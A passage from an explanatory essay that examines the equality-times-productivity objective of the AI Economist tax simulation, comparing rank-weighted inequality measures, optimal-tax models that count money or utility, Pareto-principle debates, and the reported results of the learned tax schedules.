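Later work dropped this assumption. Weymark's *Generalized gini inequality indices* (1981) treats the Gini index as one member of a wider family, in which the weights must fall as rank rises but need not fall evenly. Menahem Yaari developed a similar theory for choices under risk, then applied it to incomes in *A controversial proposal concerning inequality measurement* (1988). The paper gives axioms that lead to linear measures of this kind, and offers a way to measure how "equality minded" a policy maker is.

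The controversial part was his suggestion that economists could work out a government's weights from its existing taxes by assuming those taxes impose an equal sacrifice on everyone. The AI Economist works in the opposite direction, from weights to taxes.

Simula and Trannoy compare two such families, each with a parameter that equals 2 for the ordinary Gini index. At a parameter of 3, the weights in a large population are as follows:

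| Weights | Very bottom | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| S-Gini family, parameter 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| "A" family, parameter 3 | 1.5 | 1.13 | 0.29 |

The S-Gini family emphasizes poverty, because a transfer between two people a given number of ranks apart counts for more near the bottom. As its parameter rises, the measure approaches one that depends only on the poorest person. In the "A" family, such transfers count for more near the top, and the measure approaches a plain average as the parameter rises.

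Creedy and Subramanian study a third option, with weights built from the Fibonacci sequence and related sequences. For four people, the Fibonacci weights are 7, 4, 2 and 1. The acceptable leak in a transfer from the second-poorest person to the poorest rises from 25 per cent under Sen's weights to 43 per cent.

A designer who thought the product penalized poverty too little could use any of these steeper weights. They all depend only on rank, so they don't reflect the size of the gap between two people.

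### Levelling down

The first two societies in the earlier table differ only in the richest agent's extra 980 coins. If a planner destroyed those coins, one agent would lose, nobody would gain, and the score would stay at 80. The planner therefore has no reason either to destroy the coins or to keep them.

The result changes if the designer raises equality to a power before multiplying. With equality squared, the society of 20, 20, 20 and 1,000 scores about 6, while the society in which everyone has 20 still scores 80, so the planner would earn a large reward for destroying the coins. With the square root of equality, the first society scores about 291, and destroying the coins would lower the score to 80.

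The general rule is simple for the richest agent. As long as it stays the richest, equality × total is a constant, A, whatever it holds. With an exponent of n on equality, the score is therefore

Aⁿ × total¹⁻ⁿ.

If equality is raised to the power n, the score rises with the richest agent's coins when n is below 1, stays flat when n is 1, and falls when n is above 1. With equality squared, gains to agents below the richest can also lower the score. In the ten-agent world, a gain to the second-richest agent does so once equality is above about 0.44.

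Economists call a welfare measure monotonic if it rises whenever somebody gains and nobody loses. *Inequality, Welfare and Monotonicity* (Amiel and Cowell, 1997) works out when a score based on mean income and an inequality index has this property. With the Gini index and a large population, the score is monotonic only if a 1 per cent rise in mean income can offset a fall of more than 1 per cent in equality. The plain product trades them one for one. That rate looks the most neutral, but it is also the limit, and giving equality any more weight would let levelling down raise the score.

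Their example of a formula beyond the limit is the mean multiplied by (1 − Gini)/(1 + Gini), which the economists John Chipman and Camilo Dagum had proposed. Three people earn 3,500, 4,000 and 4,500, and then the richest person's income rises to 4,600. Chipman and Dagum's index falls from 3,579 to 3,572, although nobody is worse off. Sen's formula, the mean multiplied by one minus the Gini index, rises from 3,778 to 3,789. The AI Economist's score stays at 11,000.

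The levelling-down objection comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*. If inequality is bad in itself, then a disaster that brings the better-off down to everyone else's level must be an improvement in one respect, even if it helps nobody. One of Parfit's examples is blinding the sighted in a society where some people are already blind. The objection is that this would not be better in any respect.

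Egalitarians usually reply that equality is one value among several, and that levelling down is wrong overall because it makes things better in one way but much worse in others. Larry Temkin also attacked the assumption behind the objection, that an outcome can't be worse in any respect unless it is worse for someone. He argued that a world where the wicked flourish and saints suffer is unjust, and would be better in one respect if the wicked fared no better than the saints, even if the saints gained nothing.

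The first reply doesn't defend the plain product, because the reply requires levelling down to be worse overall, and the product is the same before and after levelling down. With an exponent below 1 on equality, levelling down would lower the score, as these egalitarians want. The ordinary Gini index would have the same effect in a small population.

Parfit contrasted equality with priority, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is, regardless of how anyone else is doing. The geometric mean fits that view fairly well, because it ranks societies by the sum of the logarithms of people's incomes, and each person's term depends only on their own income. An extra coin for the richest person always adds something to that sum. Rank weights, by contrast, depend on what others have. An agent with 30 coins has a weight of 2 if the others hold 40, 50 and 60, but a weight of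 0 if they hold 5, 10 and 20.

Some people may still want to give the richest person's gains no weight. Amiel and Cowell acknowledge that monotonicity does not have universal support, and *Efficiency Criteria and the Sen-type Social Welfare Function* proposes an alternative to Sen's formula because not everyone accepts it. Giving those gains no weight is defensible, but it needs an argument for why they don't matter. In the AI Economist's score, the zero weight is a side effect of rescaling the Gini index.

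The planner also won't necessarily strip the richest agent of its money. The zero applies only to coins above the second-richest agent's holding, and the richest agent is useful to the others. Zheng and colleagues found that when the tax rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins rose, the most skilled builder bought fewer materials. Prices and trade fell, and so did the incomes of the two least skilled agents, who never earned enough to pay that rate. To protect those agents' incomes, the planner has to preserve the builder's incentives, even when the builder's own coins add nothing to the score.

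### Inequality and polarisation

Rank weights can also express a concern about polarization, which the Gini index does not capture. Suppose four agents hold 10, 30, 50 and 70 coins. The second gives 10 coins to the first, and the fourth gives 10 to the third, which leaves 20, 20, 60 and 60. Both transfers go from richer to poorer, so the Gini index falls from 0.31 to 0.25 and the AI Economist's score rises from 93.3 to 106.7. But the agents, whose holdings were evenly spread, are now split into a poor group and a rich group with nobody in between.

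Polarisation measures are meant to capture this. Prete, Sommacal and Zoli (2018), in *Optimal Non-Welfarist Income Taxation for Inequality and Polarization Reduction*, follow earlier work by Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray in describing polarisation as a combination of how far apart groups are and how strongly people identify with their own group. Identification increases as a group's members become more alike. Prete and colleagues divide the population at the median, and equalising incomes within either half increases polarisation on their measure.

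For four agents, their simplest polarisation index is

polarisation = (3 × (C₃ − C₂) + (C₄ − C₁)) ÷ (4 × total coins).

The gap between the two agents next to the median counts three times as much as the gap between the extremes. In the example, the transfers raise polarisation from 0.19 to 0.25. Total coins multiplied by one minus polarisation falls from 130 to 120, so a planner maximising this score would oppose the transfers, which the product rewards.

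Written as a weighted sum, this polarisation-averse score uses the same four weights as the ordinary Gini index in a different order:

| Agent | Weight, ordinary Gini | Weight, polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest | 7/4 | 5/4 |
| Second | 5/4 | 7/4 |
| Third | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Richest | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Both sets of weights favour the lower half over the upper half, so both scores rise when money moves from the upper half to the lower. The weights differ within each half. Under the polarisation weights, a coin for the poorest agent counts for less than a coin for the second-poorest, which is hard to accept if your main worry is poverty. The measure makes more sense if you worry about society splitting into two hostile classes.

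The polarisation weights violate the transfer principle, as must any measure designed to penalise this kind of clustering. Some economists treat the principle as open to revision. Chateauneuf and Moyes (2005) study weaker requirements, including one based on how deprived people are relative to those above them. For distributions with the same mean, they find that if a sum of separate functions of each person's income meets any of these weaker requirements, it also meets the standard one, whereas Yaari's rank weights can meet a weaker requirement without meeting the standard one.

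## Money against well-being: the taxes the product recommends

The rank weights in the product apply to coins. A planner could instead apply them to utility, here coins minus a penalty for effort, and this can reverse the policy it chooses. In one case below, the planner taxes earnings at 29 per cent when it weights utility but subsidises them at 25 per cent when it weights coins.

### A flat tax under two objectives

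A model with a single flat tax rate is enough to show the difference. Every part of the model is standard in tax theory, but the figures are original calculations, not published results.

Each person has an ability, a, which is the amount they would earn if there were no tax. Abilities average 1 and have a Gini index of G. People keep a share k of their earnings, so the tax rate is 1 − k, and the government divides the revenue equally. Each person earns

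earnings = k^e × a,

where e is the elasticity of income, the percentage by which earnings rise when k rises by 1 per cent. If e is 0.25, a 50 per cent tax lowers everyone's earnings by about 16 per cent. If e is 1, it halves them.

Average earnings are k^e, so everyone receives (1 − k) × k^e from the government, and

net income = k^e × (k × a + 1 − k).

Relative to the average, the tax shrinks every gap by a factor of k, so the Gini index falls from G to kG. With the ordinary Gini index, the product per person is

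money score = k^e × (1 − kG).

Raising k by 1 per cent increases the first factor by e per cent and lowers the second by about kG/(1 − kG) per cent. The score peaks where the two are equal, at

k = e ÷ ((1 + e) × G).

The second objective needs a cost of effort. The one that makes people respond to taxes in exactly this way is

cost of effort = a × (earnings ÷ a)^(1 + 1/e) × e/(1 + e).

At the earnings people choose, this comes to e/(1 + e) of their take-home pay. With e at 1, half of a person's take-home pay only makes up for the effort of earning it. With e at 0.25, a fifth does. Subtracting this cost from net income and applying the same rank weights gives

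utility score = k^e − k^(1+e) × (e + G)/(1 + e),

which peaks at

k = e ÷ (e + G).

For a society with a Gini index of 0.4 before tax, the best tax rates are:

| Elasticity of income | Best rate, money score | Best rate, utility score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 77.3% | 80.0% |
| 0.25 | 50.0% | 61.5% |
| 0.5 | 16.7% | 44.4% |
| 0.67 | 0% | 37.5% |
| 1 | −25.0% | 28.6% |

The planner that maximises the money score sets the lower rate whenever G is below 1. People stop working when the last coin they take home is only just worth the effort. If a slightly lower tax leads someone to earn one more coin, that person gains almost nothing from it and the rest of society gains only the tax on it, but the money score rises by the whole coin. The error is small when people barely respond to taxes and grows as they respond more.

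At a tax rate of zero, an extra coin of earnings brings in no revenue. A small subsidy to work then barely changes total utility but widens the gaps between people, so a planner that maximises the utility score never introduces one. The formula gives the same result, because e/(e + G) is below 1 whenever there is any inequality. The other planner has no such reason to stop at zero, so it may subsidise work.

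### A subsidy that leaves the poor with nothing

The bottom row of the table is easier to judge with specific incomes. Suppose that, without a tax, half of a large population earns 0.2 and the other half earns 1.8. The mean income is 1 and the Gini index is 0.4, so the money score is 1 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.60.

With an elasticity of 1, the planner maximising that score sets k at 1.25, which gives people a 25 per cent subsidy on their earnings. Everyone responds by earning a quarter more, which raises earnings to 0.25 in the poor group and 2.25 in the rich group. The subsidy costs 0.0625 for each poor person and 0.5625 for each rich one, an average of 0.3125, which the planner collects from everyone as an equal poll tax. A poor person's earnings and subsidy also total 0.3125, so the poll tax takes all of it.

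| | No tax | 25% subsidy | 28.6% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net income, poor | 0.20 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Net income, rich | 1.80 | 2.50 | 1.12 |
| Utility, poor | 0.10 | −0.16 | 0.26 |
| Utility, rich | 0.90 | 1.09 | 0.66 |
| Gini index of net income | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Money score | 0.600 | 0.625 | 0.510 |
| Utility score | 0.300 | 0.156 | 0.357 |

The planner has raised its score, increased inequality and left half the population working harder for no income. The rank weights allow this because they limit how much a poor person's loss can count. In this society, a coin has an average weight of 1.5 in the poor group and 0.5 in the rich group. Each poor person loses 0.2 and each rich person gains 0.7, so the weighted gain (0.35) exceeds the weighted loss (0.30). Total utility falls even though total income rises by a quarter.

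This result depends on several assumptions, some of them strong. The planner subsidises work only if e/(1 + e) is larger than G. At a Gini index of 0.4, the elasticity has to exceed two thirds, which is higher than any value Prete and colleagues use in the simulations described below. The threshold is lower in a more equal society, and at a Gini index of 0.2 an elasticity of 0.25 is enough to bring the best tax to zero.

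The planner also needs a poll tax. Because the planner has only one rate for everybody, 90 per cent of the subsidy goes to the rich group. People in the model value each coin equally however many they have, so a poll tax can't make them work more by making them feel poorer. The recommended rate also depends on the size of the population. With the AI Economist's correction to the Gini index, a society of ten people split between the two groups would get a 12.5 per cent subsidy, but a society of four would get a tax of about 6 per cent.

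If negative tax rates are not allowed, as in the AI Economist, a planner maximising the money score sets the rate to zero. There is then no redistribution, and the poor group's net income stays at 0.2, whereas a planner maximising the utility score would raise it to 0.31. Ruling out negative rates therefore prevents the worst outcome, but the money score is still not a good guide to the tax.

### Rank weights on utility with a full tax schedule

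Real income taxes have more than one rate. Simula and Trannoy work out the best schedule for a planner who can set a different marginal rate at every income and applies rank weights to utility. Their main simplification is that taxes don't usually change the order of people's incomes. Someone at the 70th percentile of ability is normally also at the 70th percentile of earnings and utility under any sensible schedule, so the planner knows everyone's weight before choosing the tax.

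Their formula allows for a fairly general cost of effort. With Gini weights and the cost of effort from the flat-tax model, it reduces to

t/(1 − t) = (1/e) × (1/α) × p,

where t is the marginal tax rate at a given income, and p is the share of people who are poorer.

Raising the marginal rate at one point in the distribution collects money from everyone above that point and discourages only the people at it. α measures the earnings at stake there relative to the number of people higher up, so when α is low, the increase collects money from many people and discourages little work. The factor 1/e is larger when people respond less to the tax. The last factor is the social gain from taking a coin from people above the pth percentile and sharing it among everybody. This gain is p, because people above the pth percentile have an average Gini weight of 1 − p and the population as a whole has an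 average weight of 1.

To see the shape of the schedule, suppose that e is 0.25 and α is 2 everywhere, as it is in a Pareto distribution, a common model of high incomes. The same calculation works for the two families of steeper and flatter rank weights, the S-Gini family and the "A" family, each here with a parameter of 3:

| Place in the distribution | Gini | S-Gini | "A" family |
|---|---|---|---|
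| 25th percentile | 33% | 47% | 24% |
| Median | 50% | 60% | 43% |
| 90th percentile | 64% | 66% | 63% |
| Very top | 67% | 67% | 67% |

The choice of weights matters a great deal in the lower half but hardly at all at the top. All three families give the richest person a weight of zero, so the planner collects as much revenue from the top as it can. The S-Gini weights, which emphasise poverty, lead to higher marginal rates on low incomes. Most of the revenue from those rates comes from people with higher incomes, who also pay them on the part of their income that falls in the lower bands, and it funds a larger transfer to everyone.

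In *Gini and Optimal Income Taxation by Rank*, Simula and Trannoy extend the formula to people for whom extra income is worth less as they get richer, and compare the results with American taxes. According to the published abstract, actual policy is close to optimal in some of their simulations, except at the top, where the optimal rates are much higher. The 2020 version instead emphasised that, for single people without children, the American schedule seems to reflect a dislike of differences in the upper part of the distribution, the preference that the "A" family represents.

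Neither comparison supports a planner that maximises the product of equality and money. Simula and Trannoy use the same Gini weights, but they include the burden of work in people's utility. The flat-tax model shows how much this can change the answer.

### Income targets when the government needs revenue

Prete and colleagues put the weights on net income. They study incomes because much of the political debate about redistribution is conducted in terms of income, but they take no side on whether a government should care about incomes or utilities. Earnings in their model respond to taxes as they do in the flat-tax model. One of the government's two possible objectives is the product of mean income and one minus the Gini index.

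The government here, however, has to raise a fixed sum, between 10 and 25 per cent of average untaxed income, and cannot hand any of it back. It has three tax brackets, and no rate may exceed 50 per cent. These rules exclude wage subsidies, so the government can only decide who pays.

If taxes don't change how much people work, the same tax schedule is best under every inequality measure that falls when money moves from a richer person to a poorer one. The government taxes no income below a threshold and all income above it at the maximum rate. In the simulated population, which has a Gini index of 0.37, raising 10 per cent of average income requires taxing only the richest 17 per cent of people, while raising 20 per cent requires taxing about half the population.

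A government that wants to reduce polarisation, by contrast, would tax the middle bracket at 50 per cent and leave the other two untaxed. People above the middle bracket all pay the same amount, on the part of their income that falls within it, so the gaps between their incomes don't change. Incomes within the middle bracket move closer together.

When people do respond to taxes, the best marginal rates for raising 20 per cent of average income are:

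| Goal | Elasticity | Lowest bracket | Middle bracket | Top bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less inequality | 0.1 | 0% | 18% | 50% |
| Less inequality | 0.2 | 2% | 42% | 50% |
| Less inequality | 0.5 | 17% | 50% | 25% |
| Less polarisation | 0.1 | 16% | 48% | 16% |
| Less polarisation | 0.5 | 22% | 32% | 22% |

When the goal is to reduce inequality, tax rates rise with income at the two lower elasticities. At an elasticity of 0.5, the top rate drops to half the middle one, even though the people who pay it have almost no weight in the score. Prete and colleagues explain that a lower top rate leads the highest earners to earn more, and the government can use the additional tax revenue to ease the burden on people with lower incomes.

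This reversal is less dramatic than the rates suggest. The lower top rate applies only to the richest 1 or 2 per cent of people, and it improves the score by less than half of 1 per cent over the best schedule with rising rates. The result for polarisation is more robust, because a lower top rate scores better at all three elasticities and every revenue target tested.

### Poverty targets and work

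In *Optimal Non-Linear Income Taxation for the Alleviation of Income Poverty*, Kanbur, Keen and Tuomala show that a well-known result in tax theory does not hold if a government cares only about how far people's incomes fall below a poverty line. If it is desirable for everybody to work, such a government should set a strictly negative marginal tax rate on the poorest people, so that each extra coin they earn raises their net income by more than a coin.

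The older view was that marginal tax rates should never be negative. Blomquist and Micheletto (2017) trace it to Jesus Seade's work in 1977 and 1982. Joseph Stiglitz found the first exception in 1982. It applied to highly skilled workers and arose because skilled and unskilled labour are imperfect substitutes. The poverty result has a different cause, which the flat-tax model can illustrate.

A person in the poor group earns 0.2, again with an elasticity of 1. If the government has 0.1 to spend on them, a cash grant raises their net income to 0.30. The same money pays for a wage subsidy of about 37 per cent, which leads them to work more and raises their net income to 0.37. An official whose target is income will choose the subsidy. But the person would prefer the grant, which gives them a utility of 0.20 rather than 0.19, because the extra effort under the subsidy outweighs the extra income.

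This subsidy at least goes to the poor, unlike the one in the two-group example. Both policies arise because their objectives ignore effort, but they differ greatly in who pays. Kanbur and colleagues were writing about a real choice between transfer programmes. Some withdraw benefits as fast as people earn, an effective marginal tax of 100 per cent that leaves the poor no financial reason to work. A target that rewards earnings avoids this, but a planner using utility would also have reason to avoid it, since nobody gains when people give up work they would have found worthwhile.

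In *Poverty Alleviation and Tax Policy*, Pirttilä and Tuomala (2003) suggest that poverty targets may help explain why actual tax policy departs from standard theory. That is plausible, but it isn't the only explanation for negative rates. Henry de Frahan and Maniquet (2021) combine a concern for poverty with a fairness principle that society should treat people with the same wage identically, whatever their taste for work. They also find zero and negative marginal rates on low incomes, and their formula approximates the shape of the American tax schedule for households with children. A wage subsidy for the poor is therefore weak evidence that a government has ignored the cost of effort.

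### When everyone would prefer something else

So far, each objection to the money score has involved somebody gaining and somebody losing. The score can also rise when everyone loses.

In the earlier example, two groups earn 0.2 and 1.8 coins, with an elasticity of 1. If the planner imposes a 2-coin fine on anyone who earns less than 1 coin and confiscates all earnings above 1, both groups will earn exactly 1. Nobody pays the fine, incomes are equal, and the money score rises from 0.60 to 1. But both groups are worse off: the poor group's utility falls from 0.1 to −1.5, because its members must work much harder to earn five times as much, and the rich group's falls from 0.9 to 0.72.

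This violates the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one policy to another, that policy is better. In *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, Kaplow and Shavell (2001) argue that any objective that gives weight to something other than people's utilities will, in some possible situation, favour a policy that leaves everyone worse off.

Kaplow and Shavell (2000), in *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle*, set out the proof in plain language. If an objective gives independent weight to fairness, there must be two arrangements, Fair and Unfair, that are equally good for every person but that the objective ranks differently because one is fairer. Suppose Unfair is modified to save a little administrative cost, and the savings are divided equally, perhaps a penny each. If fairness has any real weight, a penny won't reverse the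 ranking, so the objective still favours Fair, even though everyone is a penny better off under the modified Unfair than under Fair.

The same argument applies to the money score, with income in place of fairness. Suppose everyone in one society has 10 coins after effort worth 2, and everyone in another has 12 coins after effort worth 4. Everyone in both societies has a utility of 8, but the score ranks the second society higher. If each person in the second society loses half a coin, they have 11.5 coins and a utility of 7.5. The score still ranks their society above the first, where everyone is better off.

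The argument is simpler when everyone is identical, because a policy that lowers overall well-being must then lower it for each person. In the flat-tax model with identical people, a money-maximising planner would raise the wage subsidy without limit, since there is no rise in inequality to limit it, and everyone would become steadily worse off.

Kaplow and Shavell exempt from their criticism distributive goals that depend only on people's well-being, whether utilitarian or egalitarian. Gini weights on utility are such a goal, so a planner could keep the rank weights and still satisfy the Pareto principle by applying them to utilities instead of coins.

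Chang (2000), in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian*, replied that the word "any" is too strong, because the proof assumes continuity and independence. Continuity means that a tiny change in people's consumption cannot outweigh a large difference in fairness. Independence means that the ranking of two policies doesn't depend on which other policies are available. Chang described rules that drop these assumptions and follow whatever a theory of fairness recommends unless everyone prefers an alternative.

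Kaplow and Shavell objected that under such a rule a gain of a billionth of a cent per person could outweigh any amount of unfairness, which suggests that the rule gives fairness no serious weight. Chang answered that this happens only when everyone agrees to it. On his view, fairness gives people rights they can waive, so it should yield when nobody insists on it and otherwise prevail, even if the losses are large.

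Chang seems right that a principle of this kind is coherent, so the theorem doesn't refute every objective that goes beyond utility. But the theorem does apply to the money score as Zheng and colleagues wrote it. That score, equality multiplied by productivity, changes smoothly as people's coins change, at least while some coins exist, and it rates each society without regard to the alternatives. A designer could add Chang's exception by rejecting any tax schedule when another available schedule would suit everyone better. But the planner would need to know people's utilities to check that, which removes much of the appeal of scoring only money.

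A later exchange was mostly about definitions. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003), in a comment on *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, accepted the result for a single society whose members have given preferences. They pointed out that social choice theorists usually take "welfarism" to require also that the same rule for combining utilities apply whatever preferences people have. Kaplow and Shavell (2004), in a reply with the same title as the original paper, agreed but called the point irrelevant to their purpose, because the principles they were criticising already use information other than utility within a single society. The money score does too, so the single-society result is enough here.

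How much this matters for a tax planner depends on what the planner is allowed to do. The theorem shows that some possible situation is bad, but it doesn't show whether a planner with ordinary taxes will reach it. The scheme that harmed everyone relied on fining people more than they had. In the flat-tax model with rates between 0 and 100 per cent, a planner using the money score never chooses a rate that everyone would want to change in the same direction, because the richest people always want a tax at least as low as the chosen rate and the poorest always want one at least as high. The case against the 25 per cent subsidy is that it harms the poor, but it doesn't violate the Pareto principle either, since the rich group gains from it. Chang's exception would therefore not rule it out.

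## What happened when algorithms optimised the product

The AI Economist's planner raised the product of equality and productivity higher than any competing tax did. There was one set of experiments in 2020 and another that appeared as a preprint in 2021 and a journal article in 2022. Their headline figures differ, partly because they are based on different comparisons.

Both sets compare four tax systems in Gather-Trade-Build: no tax (the "free market"), the American federal rates of 2018, the planner's learned taxes, and a Saez tax. The Saez tax comes from a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. The formula computes the best marginal rate at each income from the shape of the income distribution, the elasticity of income, and weights for how much society values an extra coin at each income. Under all four systems, the agents had time to learn how best to respond.

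### The 2020 result

In 2020, Zheng and colleagues used one map with four agents and repeated the training ten times from different random starting points. The learned taxes scored 16 per cent higher on the product than the Saez tax, which came second. Compared with the free market, the learned taxes raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered productivity by 11 per cent, so the product rose by about 31 per cent (1.47 × 0.89 = 1.31). Taxing everything and sharing it equally did much worse, because it produced near-perfect equality but very little output.

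Some of the gain over the Saez tax came from heavier redistribution and some from trade. Under the Saez tax, the low earners gathered fewer materials and the best builder gathered more of its own, so it had less time to build and bought less from the others. Under the learned taxes, the builder kept buying materials, which passed some of its income to the gatherers before the planner collected any tax.

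The comparison favours the learned taxes in two ways. The planner was trained to maximise the product, while the Saez formula had a different objective, with weights inversely proportional to income. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this, although they found that the formula tended to improve the product too. The formula also needs an elasticity, which they estimated from the agents' recent incomes and tax rates. Their later work suggests that such estimates make the Saez tax perform worse than it could.

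### Six worlds and two objectives

For the later experiments, Zheng and colleagues tried a range of elasticities in each world and used the best-scoring one for the Saez tax. They also trained planners on two objectives, the product and inverse-income-weighted utility. They used six worlds: an open map with four agents, an open map with ten, and four ten-agent maps divided by water, which differ in who starts on the side with wood.

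On the open maps, the learned taxes beat the Saez tax by at least these margins:

| Objective | Four agents | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Equality × productivity | 12% | 8.6% |
| Inverse-income-weighted utility | 8% | 2% |

The 2021 preprint gives the same figures. The 12 per cent comes from a different experiment than the earlier 16 per cent, so it isn't a more precise estimate of the same thing. In the later one, training on taxes lasted two and a half times as long, agents' starting places depended on their skill instead of on chance, and the Saez tax was better tuned.

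With ten agents, the lead on the product is about four times the lead on utility. Part of the difference may come from the Saez formula's weights, which suit the utility objective better. Rank weights would have been closer to the product, but Zheng and colleagues used inverse-income weights for both comparisons. The 8.6 per cent therefore combines the benefits of learning and of optimising the right objective.

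The learned taxes had the highest average score in every world and on both objectives. But their lead over the American rates on the product was not statistically significant in one case, when the two middle-skilled agents started on the side with wood.

Zheng and colleagues also checked their method in a much simpler economy, where 100 agents each choose once how many hours to work. The Saez formula is known to give the best tax there, and the planner learned nearly the same rates. This is good evidence that the training can find an optimum. But the check used a utility-based objective, and the paper reports no similar check for the product.

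### Which tax wins depends on the metric

The Saez tax always beat the American schedule on inverse-income-weighted utility, but the American schedule often did better on the product, especially with ten agents.

The Saez tax may have differed between the two comparisons, because Zheng and colleagues tuned its elasticity separately for each objective. This makes the reversal more informative. Apart from random variation, the Saez tax tuned for utility can't score higher on the product than the one tuned for the product, and even the product-tuned tax often scored lower than the American schedule. In those worlds, replacing the utility-tuned Saez tax with the American rates would raise the product and lower weighted utility.

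This is the clearest sign in these experiments that the score and the agents' well-being can move in opposite directions, but the evidence is fairly weak. It involves two ready-made taxes, and Zheng and colleagues' significance results compare the learned taxes with each alternative, not the alternatives with one another.

Zheng and colleagues' experiments don't show a planner trained on the product raising it while utility fell. The later experiments could have tested this, but the team reports weighted utility only for the planners trained on it. They also report those planners' equality and productivity, so a reader can estimate how well a utility-trained planner does on the product, but not what maximising the product does to utility.

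Weighted utility is also an imperfect measure of well-being. Each agent's weight is inversely proportional to the number of coins it has, and the weights add up to 1. If each agent's utility were equal to its number of coins, weighted utility would be the harmonic mean of the agents' coins, which depends heavily on the poorest agents.

Because the weights depend on coins, a gain for one agent can lower the score. Suppose three agents hold 20 coins each, the fourth holds 1,000, and all have worked equally hard. If the fourth agent's holding doubles to 2,000 and nothing else changes, weighted utility falls from about 13.4 to 13.2 before subtracting effort, while the plain product stays the same. The fourth agent is better off, but its weight halves, so the average moves towards the lower utility of the three poorer agents. This is levelling down again, in an objective that was supposed to follow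 people's own well-being.

The learned tax schedules were similar under both objectives with four agents on the open map. With ten agents, they differed, particularly for incomes between 9 and 160 coins, and overall rates were lower under the product.

The flat-tax model in the previous section also gives lower rates when the planner counts only money. Zheng and colleagues estimated an elasticity of about 0.87 in the four-agent world. At that elasticity and a Gini index of 0.4, applying the AI Economist's rank weights to coins in the flat-tax model gives a best rate of about 13 per cent for four agents and, if subsidies are not allowed, zero for ten. Applying the same weights to utility gives 38 per cent for four agents and 34 per cent for ten.

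The ten-agent result fits this pattern, but the similar schedules with four agents fit less well. The AI Economist's two objectives differ both in how much they favour the poor and in whether they count effort, so the experiments can't show which difference lowered the rates.

### A schedule with a hump

The American schedule is progressive, with marginal rates that rise with income. The Saez tax was mostly regressive in this simulation, with lower rates at higher incomes. The learned schedule was neither progressive nor regressive. On the four-agent open map, its average rates were highest for incomes between 39 and 160 coins and lowest in the brackets on either side, 9 to 39 and 160 to 510.

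The journal article's figure of this schedule does not indicate which objective the planner was maximising. The two objectives gave similar schedules on this map, so the omission matters little for the general shape, but it makes the accompanying results easy to misread as effects of maximising the product. In those results, the learned taxes moved 46 per cent more wealth from the best builder to the other agents than the other tax systems did, and the least skilled agents earned 9 per cent more from trading.

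In the 2020 paper, the planner's objective was the product. Its tax schedule also mixed rising and falling rates, taxing incomes above 510 coins more heavily than either the American or the Saez schedule did, and incomes between 160 and 510 coins more lightly.

The tax schedules were fairly repeatable. Zheng and colleagues measured the distance between pairs of learned schedules and found a median of 0.15 when the map and objective were the same, and 0.57 when either differed. If this is Euclidean distance across seven tax rates, the medians correspond to typical gaps of about 6 and 22 percentage points per bracket. The 0.57 figure combines changes of map with changes of objective, so it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the objective.

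The best tax schedule could differ from one world to another. On the divided map, planners maximising the product taxed incomes between 204 and 510 coins at lower rates than incomes below 84 when the two most skilled agents started on the side with wood. When those agents started on the other side, planners taxed the higher incomes at higher rates. Taxing a single top earner less raises the product only if the other agents benefit, through trade or tax revenue.

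Zheng and colleagues say they cannot explain these schedules intuitively, and take the variety as evidence that their method adapts. It probably does, but a legislator would have trouble defending a rate that nobody can explain. The researchers recognise this and describe a trade-off between a tax's simplicity and its score. They also say their conclusions are not meant for the real world, because the simulation has few agents, simple preferences and no basis in real economic data.

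### Earning in bursts

The high earners learned to bunch their income into some years, which also reduces tax under a humped schedule. As an invented example, suppose the rate is 10 per cent on the first 40 coins, 60 per cent between 40 and 160, and 10 per cent above that. An agent that earns 160 coins in each of two years owes 76 a year, or 152 in total. If it earns 40 in the first year and 280 in the second, it owes 4 and then 88, a total of 92. It earns 320 coins either way, but in the second case its income passes through the 60 per cent band only once.

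Zheng and colleagues saw bunching under the learned and Saez taxes but not under the American schedule. American rates rise with income, so the same pattern would raise the total tax bill from about 65 to about 78 coins.

Bunching costs the planner revenue. Across all the tax systems, agents tended to bunch their income more when the planner collected more tax. The learned taxes lost the most revenue to bunching but still raised the most after those losses. The planner learned alongside agents that were already bunching, so its final score accounts for it.

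This makes the learned taxes more credible than taxes designed for people who never adjust the timing of their income, but it doesn't show that they would work however people responded. The agents could not hide income, emigrate, or lobby for different brackets, so the planner's training did not cover these responses.

### An elasticity that nobody measured

The Saez formula for the marginal rate at a given income is

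rate = (1 − G) ÷ (1 − G + a × e).

G is the average weight on people above that income, a describes how incomes are distributed around it, and e is the elasticity of income. A higher elasticity means a lower tax.

To estimate the elasticity e for the four-agent open map, Zheng and colleagues trained agents under a range of flat taxes and recorded their total income. A 1 per cent rise in the share of earnings that agents kept went with a rise of about 0.87 per cent in total income. But when they tried different values of e in the formula, the Saez tax scored best on both objectives with a value of about 3.

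The difference greatly affects the tax rate. If G is 0.5 and a is 2, the formula gives a rate of 22 per cent with an elasticity of 0.87 and about 8 per cent with an elasticity of 3. A planner that used the measured value would therefore have set the rate much too high by its own standard.

Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the mismatch to trade. The formula assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else's income. In the simulation, a tax on the best builder also hurts the agents who sell wood and stone to that builder. A higher assumed elasticity lowers all the rates, which roughly compensates for the damage the formula leaves out.

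This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. The estimate of 0.87 comes from the agents' total income after they had all adjusted, so it already includes some effects of trade. The formula also assumes a single tax year, which leaves out bunching. Zheng and colleagues do not measure how much each problem contributes.

The elasticity of 3 is the setting at which a formula that doesn't fit this economy does the least harm, not a measure of how much people respond to taxes. If people did respond that strongly, a flat 50 per cent tax would reduce total income by 87.5 per cent, whereas the measured elasticity implies a fall of about 45 per cent. Someone tuning a real tax system could not find the best setting this way, because they would have to run the economy repeatedly under different taxes.

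### Taxes on human players

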